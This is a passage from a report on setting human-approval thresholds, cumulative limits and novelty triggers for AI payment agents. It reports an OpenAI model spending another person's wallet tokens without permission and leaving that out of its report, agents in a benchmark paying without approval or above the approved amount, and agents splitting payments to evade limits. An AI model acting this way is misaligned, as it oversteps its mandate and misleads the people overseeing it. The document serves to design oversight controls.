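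Rules about end states can also fail, because they cover only the bad states somebody has thought of. They reduce the problem from thousands of sequences to perhaps a dozen outcomes, but the list could always be missing one.

### Two incidents

On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading application. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, the task allowed the model to deploy new contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on a test network called Sepolia if it could not find existing ones. Deployment costs a fee, and nobody had given the model a funded wallet. When it failed to obtain free test tokens, it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were public, checked 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens and spent them without the owner's permission.

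Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model's written reasoning considered whether taking the tokens was ethical, then concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned and had no value. The tokens had no monetary value, so the owner lost no money. But the model decided whether it was allowed to take them by estimating the harm itself, and a model that does this with test tokens might do it with a customer's account.

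The mandate criterion would have stopped the transaction if something other than the model had enforced it. A signing service that accepted only wallets assigned to the task would have rejected this wallet. An amount limit would not have stopped the transaction, because the amount was worth nothing. A human reading the model's final report would not have caught it either, because the report left out where the money came from. OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, three months later, while expanding its monitoring of earlier activity. It responded with safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases. These are probably more dependable than asking the model to seek permission, because they remove the opportunity.

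In the other incident, which involved real money, an AI trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026) republished the case from the financial comparison site Finder. The user is responsible in such cases.

Read literally, the irreversibility criterion might have sent this payment to a human, but it would also have sent every other tip, and nobody would use a bot that worked that way. A cap on tips of, say, $50 would have put the transfer outside the bot's mandate. The wallet software would have to check the cap against the sum actually leaving the account, because a bot that is wrong about the amount will repeat the mistake when checking itself.

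### Keeping the list short

Lists like this can grow until they include every action. After a loss, adding another action is the easy response, and any manager who later removes it risks blame for the next loss. People can also interpret the criteria more and more broadly, since almost every action affects somebody. The example company could end up with a human approving all 10,000 payments again, and reviewers with that many cases would soon approve them by habit. Certavixx Technologies calls this "oversight-decay risk".

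The company can resist this by requiring whoever proposes an entry to name the criterion it meets and explain why an amount limit would not be enough. Paying an invoice a week late would not qualify, because the supplier can charge interest and the cost is small. Each entry should also have a review date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it and removing it does not look reckless.

Engineers can also shorten the list by making some actions reversible. Deleting files no longer needs approval if the system keeps a copy for 90 days where the agent cannot reach it. Goujon's demand for reversibility is more useful as advice to engineers than as a rule about which payments an agent may make.

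Reviewing a short list of actions need not cost much. Using invented figures of 30 supplier bank detail changes and 10 other listed actions a month, the company would pay €480 for 40 reviews, compared with €120,000 to review every payment.

Evidence from other firms would help a firm decide which actions belong on the list. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will cover significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a dangerous action before anyone loses money, though a nervous firm could add an entry for each one. Certavixx argues that firms find it harder to decide where to set approval boundaries than to adopt controls, and it wants published examples that explain why a firm chose its boundary.

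These defences work least well for decisions about people, because "similarly serious" has no clear boundary. When in doubt, the firm should keep such a decision on the list, since a wrong refusal can cost the customer far more than the illustrative €12 the firm spends on a review.

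## Setting the amount above which a human must approve

The example agent mostly pays invoices from suppliers whose details have not changed. Such a payment needs human approval only if it is large, so the company has to decide what counts as large. It can start by comparing what a review costs with what it saves.

### The break-even amount

Reviewing a payment saves money only if the payment is wrong, the reviewer notices, and the company would not have got the money back anyway. On average, a review is worth its cost when

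error rate × unrecovered share × catch rate × amount > cost of a review

The break-even amount is therefore the cost of a review divided by the product of the other three numbers. With the example agent's illustrative figures, it is €12 / (0.002 × 0.4 × 0.7), or about €21,400.

We can check this with a payment of €21,429. Without a review, the company loses an average of €17.14 (0.2% × 40% of the amount). The reviewer misses 30% of errors, so with a review the company still loses an average of €5.14, which together with the €12 spent on the review also comes to €17.14. For any larger payment, the review is cheaper.

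Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should check a field only if the cost of checking, plus the loss that remains afterwards, is less than the expected loss without a check. Lonkar points out that no single cut-off suits every field, because errors in some fields do more damage than errors in others. Payment thresholds should also vary, and a company should set lower ones for payment methods through which it recovers less money.

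Having a person review very small payments costs more than it saves. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports a median payment of $0.007 in live use. Checking the test payments cost $138 and protected $18 of payments. Human review accounted for $123 of that cost, at an assumed $1 an item. Even at ten cents a review, the checks would have cost more than the payments they protected. The benchmark concludes that for payments this small, a person should examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review individual payments.

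### How far the threshold moves

The table shows the example agent's break-even amount for different error rates and unrecovered shares. The figures are illustrative and assume a €12 review that catches 70% of errors.

| Error rate | 10% never recovered | 40% never recovered | Nothing recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | €342,900 | €85,700 | €34,300 |
| 0.1% | €171,400 | €42,900 | €17,100 |
| 0.2% | €85,700 | €21,400 | €8,600 |
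| 1% | €17,100 | €4,300 | €1,700 |

The highest amount is 200 times the lowest. Halving the error rate doubles the threshold, and so does halving the unrecovered share.

If reviewers caught only 35% of errors, the break-even amount would double to €42,900, so the company would send them fewer payments to review. That is the right choice on cost alone, but the company would do better to find out why reviewers miss so many errors.

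A threshold that is somewhat wrong costs little. Suppose the true error rate is 0.4%, so the company should review every payment above €10,700, but its threshold is still €21,400. It loses at most €12 on each payment between those amounts by skipping the review. A company that can't decide between €15,000 and €25,000 can reasonably pick either. Being wrong by a factor of ten is much more serious, and the error rate is the input most likely to be wrong by that much.

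### Where the inputs come from

The cost of a review is the easiest input to measure, because the company can time its staff. The company should also count the cost of delays and of correct payments that reviewers stop by mistake. Lonkar lists both as complications that the simple rule leaves out. If reviewers wrongly held 5% of payments and each mistake cost €50 to fix, the cost of a review would rise to about €14.50 and the threshold to €25,900.

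The company estimates the unrecovered share from its records of past mistakes. The example agent makes about 240 wrong payments a year, but on the illustrative figures only about one of them would be above €100,000. The company would soon know how much it recovers from small mistakes, but it would be guessing about large ones, where the recipient is more likely to be a fraudster. To measure the catch rate, the company has to give reviewers errors it already knows about.

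The error rate is harder to establish because a good agent makes so few errors. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each made no payment or budget errors in 80 payment tasks, but 80 tasks are too few to establish an error rate as low as 0.2%. According to Lonkar, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate after *n* independent trials without an error is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 80 tasks the limit is 3.7%. At that rate the example company's break-even amount would be under €1,200, but if the agent never made errors, no payment would need a review.

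The company would need about 1,500 payments without an error to show that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The payments would also have to be independent. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials. An agent that can read one of them can probably read them all, so 1,500 such invoices might provide little more evidence than one.

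Error rates also vary widely between models. When sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark* tried to charge twice for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks in which a seller tried to cheat the agent, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. A company that changes to a cheaper model should not rely on its old error rate. It may also want a lower threshold for payments unlike those it has tested, since the error rate for them is probably higher.

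The company's own payments are a better source for the error rate than any benchmark, provided it looks for errors among the payments nobody reviewed. Counting complaints will give too low a figure, because suppliers who are overpaid may keep quiet. Checking a random sample of payments below the threshold avoids this problem but is slow. At 100 a month, the company would need 15 months to complete 1,500 checks, and it may well have changed the model by then.

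### A ceiling for losses too large to average

Under the break-even formula, a 1-in-500 chance of losing €160,000 counts the same as a certain loss of €320. This is reasonable for a company that could survive losing €160,000 several times, but a poor guide for one that could not pay its staff after losing it once.

The formula's threshold also rises as the agent improves. If the illustrative error rate fell to 0.01%, the break-even amount would be almost €430,000, which is more than the average payment in the agent's top band. Large mistakes would be rarer, but each would still do as much damage.

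The company therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well. The ceiling should come from its risk appetite, meaning the losses its board is willing to accept. Suppose the board will not accept a loss of more than €50,000 on one payment. The company might recover none of the money it pays out, so every payment above €50,000 must go to a human, whatever the formula gives. The materiality threshold is then the lower of the formula's result and the ceiling. Today that is €21,400, and with a much better agent it would be €50,000.

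Human review does not guarantee that losses stay below the ceiling. The example agent proposes 600 payments a year above €100,000. At an error rate of 0.2%, there is a 70% chance that at least one is wrong. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, there is still a 30% chance that at least one wrong payment gets through during the year.

Many firms already require two people to approve large transfers, and the formula gives the amount above which the second review is worth its cost. If both people catch 70% of errors and work independently, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, or 21% of all errors. The second review pays for itself above 12 / (0.002 × 0.4 × 0.21), or about €71,400. It would cut the yearly chance of a wrong payment above €100,000 getting through to about 10%. If the second approver signs because the first one did, the second review adds €12 in cost without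 catching any more errors.

Some boards will find 10% too high. They can stop the agent from proposing payments above a certain size and have staff prepare those instead.

Lonkar's framework also separates hard limits from the cost calculation. Before testing the system, a firm decides the highest error rates it will tolerate and how much work its reviewers can handle. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the system does not qualify to run unsupervised, and Lonkar rules out relaxing the threshold once the test errors are known. Firms will be most tempted to do so when reviewers have a backlog, since raising the threshold clears it at once.

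### One misread contract, 300 payments

The break-even formula applies to one payment at a time, so it does not account for errors that share a cause. In another illustrative example, the company has a contract that pays bonuses to some of its couriers. The agent misreads who qualifies and pays €900 each to 300 ineligible couriers. If the company never recovers 40% of that €270,000, it loses €108,000.

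All the payments are far below €21,400. According to the formula, reviewing one of them would save 50 cents on average. If errors were independent, a batch of 300 payments would contain 0.6 wrong payments on average, but here a single mistake has made all 300 wrong.

Reviewing the agent's reading of the contract before any money went out would have been much cheaper. A €12 review with the usual catch rate would pay for itself if the chance of a misreading was more than about 1 in 6,300. Even if the review cost €120, the break-even chance would be 1 in 630. A company should therefore have someone check the agent's interpretation of anything that determines many payments, such as a new contract, a price list or a tax rule.

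Errors that spread may also justify reviewing more actions overall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, it can be best to review only some actions. For an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy under the model's parameters is to review about a fifth of all actions.

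The example agent is close to that case, with an average loss of €3.86 per unreviewed payment and a review cost of €12. However, the company should not take a fifth as its target, because the model is conceptual and has no data behind its figure for how fast errors spread. The model also treats all actions as equally harmful, so it cannot help the company choose which ones to review.

### Cumulative limits

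The company will not foresee every misreading, but a cumulative limit, which caps total payments over a period, can contain the ones the company misses. The table compares three kinds of cumulative limit, using the courier bonuses and assuming that the agent pays them over 20 working days.

| Limit | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Per payee, per month | One supplier sending twenty small invoices in place of a large one | The bonuses, because each courier receives only €900 |
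| Per day, across all payees | An agent that suddenly pays out far more than usual | The bonuses, which add €13,500 to a normal daily total of about €2.4 million |
| Per cause | The bonuses, because they all rely on one contract | Errors whose common source nobody recorded |

With a limit of €21,400 per cause, the payment system would hold the 24th bonus. By then €20,700 would have gone out, compared with €270,000 if nothing had stopped the agent.

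To count payments by cause, the system has to record what the agent relied on for each one, such as a contract, a price list or a manager's instruction. A payment with several causes should count towards the limit for each. This is more work than adding up payments by supplier or by day, but it is probably worth it, because an agent can misread a contract and repeat the mistake in hundreds of payments before anyone checks.

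The limits per payee, per day and per cause need different amounts. Payments to a supplier that normally receives €200,000 a month would exceed a €21,400 limit within days, every month, and reviewers would get used to approving them without checking. Limits per payee and per day should follow past spending, perhaps 120% of the highest total in the past year. The limit per cause can be tighter because a human can lift it once for a whole set of payments. After checking the contract, a manager might approve up to 300 bonuses totaling €270,000, and the agent could then pay them without asking again.

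The period a limit covers also matters. In the earlier example of a changed bank account, the agent sent a fraudster €8,000 a month for three months. A monthly limit of €21,400 would have allowed all three payments, whereas a quarterly limit of the same amount would have held the third. That would have saved €8,000 at best, so a quarterly limit is no substitute for confirming the new account.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, checks each request against a cap on single transactions and against limits on total spending per day, week and month. It rejects any request that would exceed one of them. The totals include money reserved for payments still in progress, because otherwise two €15,000 requests arriving together could both pass a €20,000 limit. The periods roll forward continuously, so an agent can't spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next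 day's just after.

A company copying this design should change two things. Under AESP, a request goes through if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so a generous emergency policy can override a strict everyday one. AESP makes its users responsible for avoiding overly broad policies and requires a human to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, but it would be safer to make each payment satisfy every limit that applies. AESP also keeps separate totals for each agent, so two agents could each pay half of the courier bonuses without reaching a limit. The company needs totals across all its agents.

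The payment system should enforce all of this, because agents don't reliably wait for approval or keep to what a human approved. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking tasks in which each approval covers one action and one amount. Google's Gemini carried out twelve actions without prior approval and five above the approved amount. In one case it transferred $51,800 with authority for only $43,650, even though it had read the revised request as still pending. Anthropic's Opus carried out eleven actions without approval. An approval should therefore release a payment only to the payee and for the amount that the human saw, and any change should send the payment back to the human.

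### Splitting

People have long split transactions to get around limits. Where banks must report cash deposits above a certain amount, some customers avoid a report by dividing a large sum into smaller deposits, often on different days or at different branches, which is called structuring. Similarly, a manager who can approve purchases of up to €10,000 but wants €18,000 of equipment might place two orders of €9,000, either to favour a friend's company or to avoid waiting a week for a signature. An AI agent or an attacker could also split a payment so that each part stays below the amount that requires human approval.

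Limits per payee and per cause catch many split payments because they add related payments together. The company can also look for an unusual number of payments just under the threshold, for example by comparing the count between €19,000 and €21,400 with the counts in neighbouring ranges. Investigators can then examine any cluster there, though it does not prove that anyone is avoiding review, since a supplier may charge €20,000 for a common service.

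Random checks below the threshold also help, because staying under the limit no longer guarantees that a payment will avoid review. Besides catching errors, these checks give the company the evidence it needs about its error rate.

Faster approval is an underrated way to discourage order splitting. A manager who can get a signature in ten minutes has much less reason to split an order to stay below the threshold, and one who still does is more likely to have something to hide.

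### Limits firms already use

Many firms have a delegated authority table, which lists how much each grade of employee may commit the firm to spending. For example, a table might allow a team leader €5,000, a head of department €50,000 and the finance director €500,000, and require the board to approve anything larger. A firm that introduces an agent may be tempted to give it its own limit in this table, or to let it use the limit of whichever manager runs it.

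This would probably give the agent too much authority. A head of department might commit €50,000 a few times a year and would remember doing so, but an agent with the same limit could do it many times in an hour. The limits in such a table work partly because people are slow, so an agent's row needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit per payment.

The table is still useful for deciding who should approve. If the agent's rule only requires "a human", a team leader with a €5,000 limit could approve a payment of €400,000. The approver should have authority for the full amount, or for the combined total of linked payments.

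Auditors use materiality to judge whether an error in the accounts is large enough to mislead the people who rely on them, and they often start from a percentage of profit. If the example company makes a profit of €10 million and its auditors use 5%, the result is €500,000. This would be far too high as a payment threshold, because even the agent's largest payments average €400,000. It also doesn't reflect how often the agent is wrong or what a review costs. A board discussing a ceiling may find it of some use as an upper bound.

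### Scoring schemes for agents

Some published schemes score the agent as a whole. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give one of the most explicit, with a score that decides how much testing an agent needs:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 and 5 points, up to a total of 20 for all tools. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that does something irreversible, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, which has the strictest tests, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

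Suppose the example agent has an impact of 10, pays routine invoices without asking (autonomy 4), and has three internal read-only tools, one tool for drafting payments and one for sending them. Its tool score is 9 and its total is 27.6, which puts it in Tier 2. Adding five more internal read-only tools would raise the total to 28.6 and move the agent to Tier 1, although it could do no more harm than before. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that many tools alone cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3, but their proof does not cover an agent already close to the Tier 1 boundary.

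Human approval has a larger and more worrying effect on the score. If a person had to approve every payment, autonomy would drop to 1 and the total to 9.6 or less. The agent would then fall to Tier 3, which requires only basic output checks. The scheme in effect relies on reviewers to make up for the missing tests, but the example company's reviewers miss 30% of errors. The Financial Stability Board's June draft avoids this by having firms assess an agent's risk twice, before and after taking controls into account. A company using the score could do the same by first calculating it without human review.

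Narayanan and Nagaraj themselves chose the weights and tier boundaries for the score they call "calibrated", and tried them on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. They acknowledge that a firm would need to calibrate the cap on tools against its own operational data. Goujon's book includes escalation thresholds by risk level and amount, but leaves their values to future work and to each firm's risk appetite. The example company therefore can't use either scheme to decide whether its threshold should be €10,000 or €50,000.

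Research on fraud detection comes closer to using real data. *Agentic Commerce Bench* measures how often its detector misses fraud and raises false alarms, but assumes the cost of a review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tests a rule for deciding which transactions a fraud department can approve or block automatically. Auditors check a random sample of transactions, including some that the system would have handled alone. The department may automate a group of transactions only if recent audits show that the error rate is below a limit the department has set, and human analysts handle the rest.

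Deng ran the rule on three sets of past transactions with simulated audits. Under the assumption that the risk did not change over time, the system handled between 67% and 84% of transactions automatically. People still had to review between 24% and 46%, partly because the audits also took work. Too few audits made the department wait longer for permission to automate, while too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

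Deng also proves that past audits cannot establish an agent's current error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast the rate can change. This applies to the example company's 0.2% as much as to a fraud score. The company could therefore set its €21,400 threshold to drop if its random checks lapsed or the supplier released a new version of the model, and raise it again only when new evidence justified doing so.

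## Sending new and uncertain cases to a human

The example agent's illustrative threshold of €21,400 is based on an assumed error rate of 0.2% for every kind of payment. Unfamiliar cases are likely to have a higher error rate, so a novelty trigger sends them to a human even when the amount is small. In interviews for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives at four payments companies point to unfamiliar activity and conflicting information, as well as payment size, as reasons for an employee to step in.

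### What can be new

A case is "new" if the agent's tests did not cover it, even if the company has handled similar cases before. Staff may have paid a Turkish haulier for ten years, but if the tests contained no Turkish invoices, nobody knows how well the agent reads them.

| What is new | Example | What the company can watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | A supplier the company has never paid | No earlier payment to that supplier |
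| The product | The first equipment lease after years of ordinary purchases | A type of contract missing from the tests |
| Market conditions | A supplier's bank is close to failing | Sharp moves in exchange rates or in banks' borrowing costs |
| The tool | The bank changes the date format in its payment software | A new tool or version number |
| The agent's own behaviour | It starts paying invoices it used to query | A change in how often it asks, or in how many steps it takes |

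A new payee or product is visible in the payment itself, but a change in the tool, the market or the agent may not be. If the date format changes, for instance, the agent might read 3 April as 4 March and pay a bill a month early, even though the supplier, account and amount are all familiar. After such a change, the company should therefore review a larger share of all the agent's work for a while. For example, a person could check the first 50 payments after any software update.

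### Plain rules

The simplest way to send new cases to a human is a rule such as "a human approves the first payment to any payee". The payment system looks for an earlier payment to that payee and holds the new one if it finds none. The rule needs no statistics, and the company can explain it to an auditor in a sentence. The agent's reasoning cannot override the rule, because the payment system applies it.

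The company should already have confirmed the new supplier's bank account before paying anything. The reviewer of the first payment instead checks whether anyone ordered the goods and received them.

One weakness is that a payee stops being new after a single payment. A fraudster could send an invoice for €150, wait for a reviewer to approve it, and then send one for €15,000. The company can make this harder by treating a payee as new until it has paid that payee three times over at least 90 days. It can also hold any payment more than three times the largest earlier payment to the same payee.

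### Distance from past cases

A statistical measure can detect odd combinations that nobody wrote a rule for. The company describes each payment with a few numbers, works out what is normal for that supplier, and calculates how far the new payment is from normal.

Suppose a supplier's invoices average €8,000 with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary) of €500, and arrive every 30 days on average with a standard deviation of 3 days. An invoice for €9,500 now arrives after only 12 days. The amount is 3 standard deviations above average and the timing is 6 standard deviations early. The company can combine the two like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, which gives a distance from the average of √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7. If the amount and the timing vary independently and follow a bell curve, about 99% of the supplier's ordinary invoices have a distance below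 3. This invoice is therefore unusual, although it is far below €21,400 and the payee is not new.

The simple formula gives misleading results when the numbers are related. Electricity bills are higher in cold months, so a large bill that is normal in January would be strange in July. A refinement called the Mahalanobis distance accounts for such relationships. Another method measures the distance to the most similar past payments, which suits a company with several kinds of normal payment. Software can also turn text, such as a contract clause, into a list of numbers and compare it with earlier clauses.

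The main problem with all these measures is that unusual payments are often correct and wrong payments often look normal. An invoice that a supplier sends early before a holiday gets a high score, while a fraudulent copy of the supplier's usual invoice with only the bank account changed gets a low one, unless the company included the account among the numbers used to calculate the score. Reviewers should also see what made the score high, such as "invoice 18 days early", because they can't work out what to check from "6.7" alone.

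### Choosing a cut-off with conformal prediction

The company still has to decide how high a score is too high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases and limits the rate of false alarms, without assuming a bell curve. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as a way to make any rough measure of uncertainty rigorous. For payments, it works as follows:

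1. Collect 999 payments that staff have checked and found correct, leaving out any that helped to build the score.
2. Score them and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share of correct payments the company is willing to flag by mistake, called α. Here it is 1%.
4. With *n* past cases, take the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounding up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, so the cut-off is the 990th smallest score.
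5. Flag any new payment that scores above the cut-off.

The method works because a new correct payment that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the cut-off only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 1%.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not how many errors the company will catch. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, it holds even for a useless score. If the company gave every payment a random score, it would flag 1% of the correct payments and 1% of the wrong ones.

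The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 payments the company might have collected. With any particular set, the rate will usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or 50 to 170 false alarms a month for the example agent. The 1% is an average over different kinds of payment too, so the company might flag 20% of correct payments to foreign suppliers and hardly any to domestic ones. It can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but a group needs at least 99 past cases for a 1% target. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

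### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The most important condition is that new cases resemble the old ones. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) places this condition at the core of the method's validity. If today's payment is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, its score would not help anyone pick it out of the shuffled set.

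This condition fails when the business changes. Suppose the example company buys a Polish firm and takes on 300 correct payments a month, all unlike anything in its records. If they all score above the cut-off, false alarms rise from about 100 a month to about 400, four times the target.

A sudden rise in flags is also a useful trigger for human review. The agent makes about 500 payments each working day, so the company should expect about five false alarms a day. Twenty flags in one day would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so someone should find out what has changed. Raising the cut-off until the flags stop would hide the change.

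The proper remedy is to recalibrate with recent payments. If staff check 100 random payments a month, collecting 999 takes ten months. A smaller sample is quicker to collect but makes the false-alarm rate less predictable.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the company has a good detector that flags 80% of wrong payments and 1% of correct ones. In the illustrative figures, 20 of the month's 10,000 payments are wrong, so the detector flags 16 of those, along with about 100 of the 9,980 correct payments. Only about one in seven of the roughly 116 flags is right. Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 499 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

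The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate if the detector still flags 80% of errors. The last column applies the break-even formula to the flagged payments.

| Correct payments flagged | Flags a month | Share of flags that are right | A review pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 62% | €70 |
| 1% | 116 | 14% | €310 |
| 5% | 515 | 3% | €1,380 |
| 10% | 1,014 | 1.6% | €2,720 |

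In practice the company cannot move freely up this table, because a stricter cut-off usually misses more errors as well.

One in seven flagged payments is wrong, which makes a flagged payment about 69 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. The 116 reviews would cost about €1,390 a month. If errors are equally likely in payments of every size and reviewers catch 70% of those they see, the reviews would stop about 11 wrong payments and save an average of €21,600. That saving depends on reviewers staying alert through many false alarms.

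Only 4 of the 9,884 payments the detector does not flag are wrong, so their break-even amount rises to about €105,900 and the board's €50,000 ceiling applies instead. The company should still be slow to raise its threshold, because large errors are so rare that it would take years to find out whether the detector catches them as reliably as small ones.

False alarms add up when a company uses several detectors. Three independent detectors that each flag 1% of correct payments would together flag nearly 3%, or about 300 a month. It is better to decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle in total and divide that number among the detectors.

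### Combining novelty with amount

A firm can set a lower threshold amount for human review of new cases instead of sending all of them to a human. If 2% of payments to first-time payees are wrong, the break-even amount for reviewing them is €12 / (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.7), or about €2,140, a tenth of the usual threshold.

Suppose 200 of the example agent's monthly payments go to first-time payees. At a 2% error rate, they include 4 of the month's 20 wrong payments. The other 9,800 payments have an error rate of 0.16%, which raises their threshold to €26,250. If first payments are similar in size to the rest, fewer than 60 of the 200 exceed their threshold of €2,140, and reviewing them would cost at most €720 a month.

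The threshold should probably be even lower, because a new payee may never send another invoice from which the company could deduct an overpayment. If the company recovered no overpayments from new payees, the break-even amount would be about €860.

The company can estimate the 2% error rate by having staff thoroughly check every first payment for three months. That would cover 600 payments and find perhaps 12 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%, and the threshold anywhere from €1,200 to €4,200. Even the top of that range is far below €21,400, so the case for treating new payees differently does not depend on the exact figure.

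### What an agent's stated confidence is worth

The company could also ask the agent how likely each payment is to be correct, and send a human any payment the agent rates below, say, 95%. This costs very little, and the agent may have detected a problem that no rule or distance measure covers, such as a delivery note that contradicts the invoice.

The agent's confidence is useful only if it discriminates, meaning that it is lower when the agent is wrong. Researchers also test calibration, for example whether the agent is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. An agent can have one without the other. If the example agent stated 99.8% confidence in every payment, it would be perfectly calibrated on the illustrative figures, but its confidence would not help the company choose which payments to review.

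*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. Three models wrote solutions, then agents built on the same models estimated the chance that each solution was correct.

| Model | Average confidence after the work | Actual success | Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
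| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Overconfidence is the easier problem to fix. A company that knows an agent is right 35% of the time when it states 73% confidence can correct the number afterwards. In the experiment, this kind of correction almost eliminated GPT's calibration error. But it doesn't change which answers the agent is more confident about, so it doesn't help the agent tell its good work from its bad.

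Other ways of asking helped only a little. All three models discriminated slightly better before seeing a solution than after, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring. Asking the agents to look for faults reduced their overconfidence, and it seemed to improve discrimination for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. Looking for faults also cost more, at $0.52 a task compared with $0.23.

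Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents for estimates during the work. The agents' confidence usually fell as they went on, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A company that called in a human whenever confidence dropped would mostly interrupt tasks that were going to succeed.

Trusting several models when they agree is no safer. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether it would succeed, but that prediction was right in only 13% of those cases.

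These results may not fully apply to payments. The models are about a year old and failed most of the tasks, whereas the example agent gets 99.8% of its payments right. But the ability to tell wrong payments from right ones matters more when errors are rare, because the company has to find 20 wrong payments among 10,000.

Training may improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded small models playing text-based games for confidence that matched the eventual result. The models learned to predict early on which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A payments agent trained this way might report that it has trouble with Turkish invoices but be unable to detect that it has just misread one.

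Another approach is to read confidence from the model's internal calculations instead of asking the model for it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that this worked better on command-line, database and Python tasks than existing methods based on the probabilities of the model's output words. It requires access to those calculations, which a company renting a closed model does not normally have.

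### Whether agents stop and ask

An agent that recognises a problem must also stop. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 300 programming and database tasks in which several essential facts were missing or unclear. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining quick. The agents could find most of these gaps only after starting work, and they had a tool for asking a simulated human about them.

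On the database tasks, four leading models succeeded 86% to 91% of the time when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% of the time when they had to ask for missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. Success required resolving every gap, so a company might see better results in its own work. Still, a payments agent can pay the wrong amount if it guesses what "the usual discount" means instead of asking.

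The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between recognising a problem and acting on it in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They gave GPT-5.5 64 computer tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84%), but it also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (41%).

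Better instructions and control software raised the second figure sharply on the tasks the researchers used to develop them, in one search from 45% to 94%. Improving results on new tasks was harder. In a simulated shop, a version of the agent selected only for stopping correctly did no better on unseen impossible requests, such as exchanging an item that was not in the order. On unseen requests that it could have completed, its success rate fell from 59% to 28%. A version selected for both skills kept its success rate at 59% and stopped correctly slightly more often, though the increase was too small to rule out chance.

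An agent rewarded only for asking will therefore probably do less work. A company should test the agent on matched pairs of cases, such as an invoice with a valid order number and the same invoice without one, and count both the unnecessary questions and the times it should have asked but didn't. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model in a similar way, rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming.

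The company can also take some of these decisions away from the agent. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the surrounding software stopped the work by itself in 53 of the 64 impossible tasks. The researchers gave the agent no credit for this, but stopping a wrong payment helps the company either way. The payment system could require an order number, a delivery record and the contract clause behind any discount, check each against company records, and hold the payment if one is missing, so that the agent cannot proceed on a guess.

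### The argument from financial crises

All these triggers compare the present with the past in some way. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that such comparisons fail when they matter most. They start with the lack of data, since the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43.

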